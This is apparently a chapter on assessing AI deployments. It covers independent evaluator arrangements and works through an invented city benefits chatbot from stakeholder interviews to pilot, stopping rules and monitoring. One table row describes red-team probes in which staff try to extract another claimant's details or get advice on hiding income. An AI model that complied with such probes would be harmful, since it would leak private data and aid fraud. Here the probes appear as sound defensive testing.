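Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described negotiations in which both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. One idea was to have the companies' employees watch the evaluators work. To explain a risk, however, an assessor may need the facts that a company most wants to hide from rivals.

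This concern soon arose in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

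Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is better than an SIA that omits an awkward subject without comment. But they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. The Interorganizational Committee wanted assessors to publish their methods and assumptions before a decision, so that the public could evaluate the work.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a similar safeguard. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential. In the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report that. An SIA assessor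 who needed the developer's confirmation before using an interview would learn much less about a project, although SIA interviewees are mostly residents rather than the developer's staff.

These arrangements make the developer's study more trustworthy but do little for the school's, because none of the assessors in the table will ask pupils why they stopped attempting problems. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and the companies choose the assessors.

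A different SIA arrangement, from the early 1990s, allowed about $800,000 for local governments to do their own monitoring of the effects of building the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. The US Department of Energy, the state of Texas and the collider laboratory negotiated the arrangement. Companies that sell AI tutors could similarly pay into a fund that schools use to hire their own assessors. Those assessors would still need the companies' test results and usage records.

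## Assessing one AI deployment in its setting

In this section's invented example, a city council wants a chatbot to advise people who claim help with their rent. The chatbot would answer questions about who can claim, which documents to send and when to report a change in income, but caseworkers would still decide the claims. The city's rules and all its figures are also invented, but the studies cited at each step are real.

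The city has 20,000 claimants. Its phone line and offices handle 6,000 enquiries a month, and the council hopes the chatbot will take half of them.

### Who is affected

The project manager naturally thinks first of the claimants who will use the chatbot. But it could also affect people who never open it:

- claimants who are not online and depend on a phone line that the council may later cut
- partners and children, who could lose their home if the rent goes unpaid
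- relatives and charity advisers, who would have to sort out the results of bad advice
- caseworkers, who would be left with the hardest enquiries
- people who could claim but never apply because the chatbot told them they did not qualify

The last group is the hardest to find, because the benefits office has no record of them.

Some developers would leave out harms to people who don't use their product. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of tools for anticipating the harms of AI products, participants disagreed about pupils who might feel left behind because they did not use a maths tutor. Some thought such harms crucial, while others objected to counting them. If the council also left out non-users, it would not consider what happens to the phone line.

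The council recruits 24 claimants, eight caseworkers and four charity advisers, and pays the claimants for their time. It picks six claimants from each of four groups that the chatbot might serve badly: people who are not online, people who speak little English, people with a disability or long illness, and people whose earnings change every week.

### The baseline

Before anyone uses the chatbot, experienced advisers check the records of 400 past enquiries, and the council collects figures on waiting times:

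| Before the chatbot | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Typical wait on the phone | 35 minutes |
| Callers who hang up before anyone answers | 30% |
| Enquiries that got wrong or incomplete advice | 32 of 400 (8%) |
| The same, for people who speak English at home | 20 of 320 (6%) |
| The same, for people who speak another language at home | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Time from application to first payment | 28 days |

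If the chatbot gives wrong advice 6% of the time and the council's own staff do so 8% of the time, the chatbot is wrong less often, but the mistakes may not be equally serious. An adviser who forgets to mention a form delays a payment, while someone whom the chatbot wrongly tells not to apply may lose years of benefit. The checkers therefore count the mistakes and record the likely consequence of each.

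The council should also consider what else it could do with the money. If the chatbot costs as much as two more advisers, the fair comparison is with a phone line that has two more advisers.

### Harms that claimants and caseworkers name

The interviewers begin with open questions, such as "What happened the last time you asked the office for help?" One claimant says she always phones on the first day, before she has any of her documents. In this city, benefit starts from the date someone first contacts the office, and advisers note the date of every call. Nobody had planned for the chatbot to record when people contacted it. Someone who spent three weeks asking it questions and gathering papers would lose three weeks of benefit, or £270 at £90 a week, even if it answered every question correctly.

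No test of the chatbot's answers would reveal this, and nobody would discover the rule about first contact from a heading such as "financial loss" in a general harm taxonomy.

To fix the problem, the chatbot's supplier has to record the date and the benefits office has to accept it. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) describes a method that would help here, in which participants read scenarios about generative AI in the news, then named both a remedy and who should carry it out.

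#### Asking a crowd

Interviews take time, so researchers have tried quicker ways to collect ideas. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) used ratings of 765 algorithms from a database of those used by US government bodies. For each one, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, rated whether it could have negative impacts on society and explained their answers.

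The researchers discarded about a third of the explanations because the workers had not properly justified their ratings. They then used a computer program to group the 2,560 usable explanations about societal impact by topic. Some topics were areas of society and others were concerns about algorithms, such as privacy and bias. Each extra worker added topics on average, but the gains had begun to level off by the fifth worker.

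People with similar experience may run out of ideas while others remain to be found, so this does not show that five people had found nearly everything. Crowd workers who had never claimed benefit in this city, for example, would be unlikely to think of the date of first contact, even if a hundred more were asked.

#### Writing stories

Other researchers have asked people to write fiction. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 people in the United States wrote short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, for better or worse, and explained why these effects mattered to them. The effects they imagined varied with their social background and attitudes to AI, which is a good reason to choose the writers carefully. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) used the same approach for generative AI in the news, and found that different groups of stakeholders foresaw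 different effects and suggested different remedies.

One advantage of a story over a list of worries is that the writer has to decide who does what and why. The council could ask claimants to describe a bad week in which the chatbot was the only help available. Claimants who find writing difficult could tell their story aloud.

A language model could write the stories more cheaply. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) includes a prompt for a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, about a harm from generative AI in the news. The researcher has to specify the type of harm in the prompt. The stories can therefore make a known harm more vivid for the people who discuss them, but the harms come from an existing list.

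How much control participants have also matters. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review that includes 56 papers with some participation, distinguishes four levels: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the process. People who are consulted might only rank options that somebody else has written. A claimant ranking the council's own list of worries would have had little chance to mention the phone call.

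### The reminder list

The council's staff and a few of the claimants look at a list of possible harms only after the interviews. They could adapt the one in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), which has nine broad categories and 69 narrower ones. It draws on a collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and both experts and members of the public reviewed it.

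*Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (2024) argues that even a good general taxonomy needs refining for the place where people will use the system. The staff therefore turn each entry into a question about their own service. "Privacy", for example, becomes "Who else could see a claimant's conversation?"

Asking this question reveals a harm that nobody mentioned in the interviews. Many claimants use the chatbot on computers in the city's libraries, and its page stays open when they leave. The next person could read about their debts or their new address. Claimants had not noticed this because it happens after they have gone. The supplier can fix it by clearing any conversation that has been idle for five minutes.

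#### Studies of lists and open questions

There seems to be no study in which the people affected by an AI system named harms with a list, without one and with one introduced later. Among studies of AI, *Farsight* comes closest. Its 42 participants, recruited at Google, had experience of writing prompts for language models. They worked through three products in turn:

1. They spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser, without help.
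2. They spent up to 25 minutes on a program that detects abusive text, with one of three aids. Two aids were versions of Farsight, a tool that uses AI to suggest uses of a product, people it might affect and harms. The third was a document that combined Microsoft's guidance with a taxonomy of 20 types of harm.
3. They spent up to ten minutes on an article summariser, again without help.

People who had used one version of Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and people who had used the other version named 3.00 more. Those who had used the document with the taxonomy named an average of 0.14 fewer.

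This suggests that using a fixed list once does not make people better at thinking of harms on their own. But a reminder list is meant to help while people are looking at it, and the study did not test that against having no list, because everyone had an aid in the second task. The extra harms also may not have been important. Seven raters scored all the harms, but their agreement was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

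The participants were also developers, not the people who would suffer the harms. The difficulty they mentioned most often was imagining how different people would use a product, but claimants can tell the council this directly.

Medical researchers have tested an order of work closer to the council's. In *How experiences become data*, Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013) studied 98 people in drug trials in South Africa and Tanzania. Trial staff first asked general questions about health, then went through a checklist. Researchers later interviewed 27 of those whose answers had changed.

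| | General questions | Added by the checklist | Added by interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible side effects, South Africa | 23 | 20 | 1 |
| Past and existing health problems, Tanzania | 285 | 245 | 15 |

The checklist almost doubled the number of reports in both rows. But the trial staff judged every additional side effect mild and unlikely to come from the drug, and none of the additional health problems would have changed whether someone could join the trial. The interviews added little, though they came last and covered only some of the participants. The council's list will probably also produce many extra entries, most of them minor, and occasionally one like the library computers.

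Prompts can also make people question their assumptions. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, gave 15 research interns an impact assessment template with examples and guiding questions. One intern had assumed that a tool to assist blind people could have no negative impact, but changed their mind while filling in the template.

All these researchers studied what people could imagine or remember. None of the AI studies followed a product long enough to find out which predicted harms occurred, so the council also needs to test the chatbot.

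### Tests before the pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried out a combination of tests that the council could copy. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot of its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, known as ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe three kinds of test:

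| | In NIST's pilot | For the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Testers send prepared prompts | 200 questions from past calls, with answers that caseworkers have agreed |
| Red teaming | People try to make the application break its rules | Staff try to get another claimant's details or advice on hiding income |
| Field testing | People use the application for a realistic task | 20 claimants ask about their own situations, and an adviser corrects any mistakes before they leave |

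NIST's applications planned trips, planned meals or discussed television series without giving away the plot. Experts then annotated the conversations, and the people who had taken part in red teaming and field testing answered questionnaires. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 for three of the applications, where a higher score is worse:

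| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and the television guide looked safer when tested with prepared prompts than with real people, but the meal planner looked much less safe. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that people may have missed problems that the experts noticed, that the meal planner may perform badly on isolated prompts, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use.

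The detailed scores in the pilot report make it unlikely that the first explanation is complete. According to NIST (2025), the experts themselves scored the meal planner's basic functioning at 9.00 in model testing but only 1.88 in field testing. They evidently saw worse conversations in model testing. The samples were small, however, so part of the gap could be chance.

This gives the council a reason not to rely on any single kind of test. It should also follow people for longer than NIST did. In its questionnaire, NIST asked field testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but not whether they cooked it or how it turned out.

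NIST has continued the work. On 18 September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations in the style of ARIA.

### The pilot

If the tests go well, the council tries the chatbot for twelve weeks with 2,000 people who ask about making a new claim. It gives a randomly chosen half a link to the chatbot as well as the phone number, and gives the rest only the number. Advisers later check the advice everyone got, including people who ignored the link. If the council left those people out, it would be comparing people keen enough to use the chatbot with everyone who received only the number.

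With 1,000 people in each group, the pilot has a good chance of detecting a serious problem. If the chatbot raised the rate of wrong advice from 8% to 12%, about 880 people per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. But only about 200 people in each group will speak another language at home. If the rate of wrong advice among them rose from 15% to 25%, there would be about a three in ten chance of missing the increase. The council could reduce this risk by recruiting more people who speak another language at home.

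Random allocation will not show how the chatbot affects the phone queue, because both groups share it. If the chatbot shortens the queue, both groups wait less and the comparison shows no difference. The council has to compare waiting times with the baseline instead, and allow for anything else that has changed, such as a rise in rents.

#### When to stop

The council agrees the stopping rules before the pilot begins, when nobody yet has good results to defend:

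| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals one claimant's details to another | Stop at once |
| Advisers confirm three cases of eligible people whom the chatbot told not to apply | Pause and contact everyone who got similar advice |
| More than 60 of the first 500 conversations (12%) contain wrong advice | Pause |
| The typical phone wait exceeds 45 minutes for two weeks running | Return staff to the phone line |

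The third rule would almost never stop a chatbot whose true error rate was 8%. If the true rate were 15%, the rule would stop the chatbot more than 95% of the time. At 12%, it would stop the chatbot only about half the time, so the council should not treat passing this check as proof that the chatbot is good enough.

The project manager has a reason to explain away bad results, so it would be better to give someone else, such as the head of a local advice charity, the power to pause the pilot.

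### Monitoring and a complaints route

After the pilot, the chatbot handles 3,000 conversations a month. Claimants can complain through a button in the chat, by phone or at an office, and a charity can complain on their behalf. Staff reply within five working days. If someone misses a deadline because of the chatbot's advice, the office extends it.

Complaints will still reveal only a small share of the mistakes, because most people who get wrong advice do not know it is wrong. If 8% of conversations contain a mistake and 5% of the people affected complain, the council will receive 12 complaints about 240 mistakes. Advisers therefore also check 150 randomly chosen conversations a month. These checks show how common mistakes are, and the complaints may reveal kinds of problem that nobody thought to check for.

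The council also repeats its 200 test questions whenever the supplier changes the model or the benefit rules change.

#### Auditing by users

The checks become harder if the chatbot adapts to each person. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that many auditors wrongly assume that they can specify harms outside real use, that members of a group experience harm in the same way, and that harms stay the same over time.

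For instance, the chatbot might remember a claimant's spelling mistakes and start giving shorter, simpler answers. One claimant might be grateful and another insulted, even if they have the same background. A third might like the simple answers in March but realise by June that they leave out useful details. An auditor who starts a new conversation for every test would not see these effects.

Cha wants users to be able to describe harm as it arises and influence how the system adapts to them. The council could add a button that says "Stop adjusting answers to me" and let people explain why they pressed it. But Cha also warns against making users from minority groups do extra work, or give up more personal information, to get a system that treats them properly. People worried about their rent should not have to do that extra work either.

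This is a position paper, so it contains no trial of such a system. It also covers only harms that people can recognise and report. Claimants who never learn that they lost three weeks of benefit could not report the loss, so the council would still need its random checks.

### Objections and replies

#### Cost

An assessment like this takes a lot of work, even for one chatbot in one city:

| Task | Invented hours |
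|---|---|
| Interviews with 36 people, at three hours each including preparation and notes | 108 |
| Checking 400 past enquiries, at ten minutes each | 67 |
| Going through the reminder list | 20 |
| Tests before the pilot | 120 |
| Checking advice to 2,000 people, at ten minutes each | 333 |
| Recruitment, analysis and the report | 152 |
| Total | 800 |

That is about half a year's work for one person. At £40 an hour it would cost £32,000, or £1.60 per claimant, before payments to participants. Monthly checks would add 25 hours a month. A small charity could not afford this, and even much shorter exercises can put people off. The interns in Deng and colleagues' study spent an average of 81 minutes on the study's template, and seven of the 15 did not agree that its length was suitable.

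The best reply is to match the effort to the stakes, as HIA practitioners do with mini and maxi assessments. In this example, the interviews and the list took only 128 of the 800 hours and uncovered both the lost weeks of benefit and the open library computers. If a chatbot only gave the office's opening hours, the council could talk to two caseworkers, go through the list and add a complaints button in an afternoon. If the chatbot decided claims, the council would need a larger pilot and an outside assessor.

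However, people may use a chatbot for more than its official purpose. If it runs on a general-purpose model, someone will ask the opening-hours chatbot whether they can claim, and it may well answer. The council should read a sample of conversations from the first month before concluding that the stakes are low.

Tiering would also let cities share some of the work. The supplier would test the model once for all of them, and each city would do its own interviews. A second city, for example, might have no rule about first contact but many claimants who share a phone.

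#### Results that cannot be compared

Evaluations designed for one setting are a poor way to compare deployments, for example when a national government wants to know which city's chatbot is best. NIST warns that its scores can't be meaningfully compared across applications, because each application had a different task. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST says that both general and context-specific evaluation matter and that the key is to balance them.

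Cities could do this by agreeing on a few common measures, including one definition of wrong advice, and adding local measures of their own. They should compare changes as well as final scores:

| Wrong advice (invented figures) | Before the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First city | 8% | 6% |
| Second city | 4% | 5% |

The second city has the better final score, but its claimants are worse off than before, so ranking the chatbots by final score would wrongly put that city first.

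NIST is also developing common methods that do not require identical tests. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 6 October, is meant to help organisations design evaluations for their own applications. If cities documented their evaluation designs in the same way, readers could at least tell why two results differ.

#### Small and unrepresentative samples

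NIST used the opinions of only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers to score the three applications. The council interviews 24 claimants. If a problem affects one claimant in ten, a random sample of 24 would have a 92% chance of including someone affected, but the chance falls to 21% if the problem affects one in a hundred.

The council's sample deliberately over-represents people whom the chatbot might serve badly, so it is not random. Like a public meeting about the bypass, it can reveal problems but not how common they are, so the council uses the pilot and the monthly checks to measure that.

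Even careful recruitment leaves gaps. The six claimants who speak little English may all share a first language, and Cha points out that relying on a few representatives can hide disagreements within a group. People too ill or too busy to attend an interview will also be missing. Caseworkers and charity advisers can describe some of their problems, but may not know about people who have given up asking for help.

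#### Commercial secrecy

The supplier may refuse to reveal the chatbot's instructions, its earlier test results or complaints about it from other cities. The council can still do much of the assessment by interviewing claimants, measuring its own baseline and checking the answers people receive. It can publish these results without disclosing how the chatbot works.

NIST decides before each evaluation how much information it will make public, and its example scores from the ARIA pilot identify the applications only by letter. The council cannot hide which chatbot its residents are using, but it can write access to conversation records and the right to publish error rates into the contract before it buys, when it has the most bargaining power. It should also insist on notice of every change to the model.
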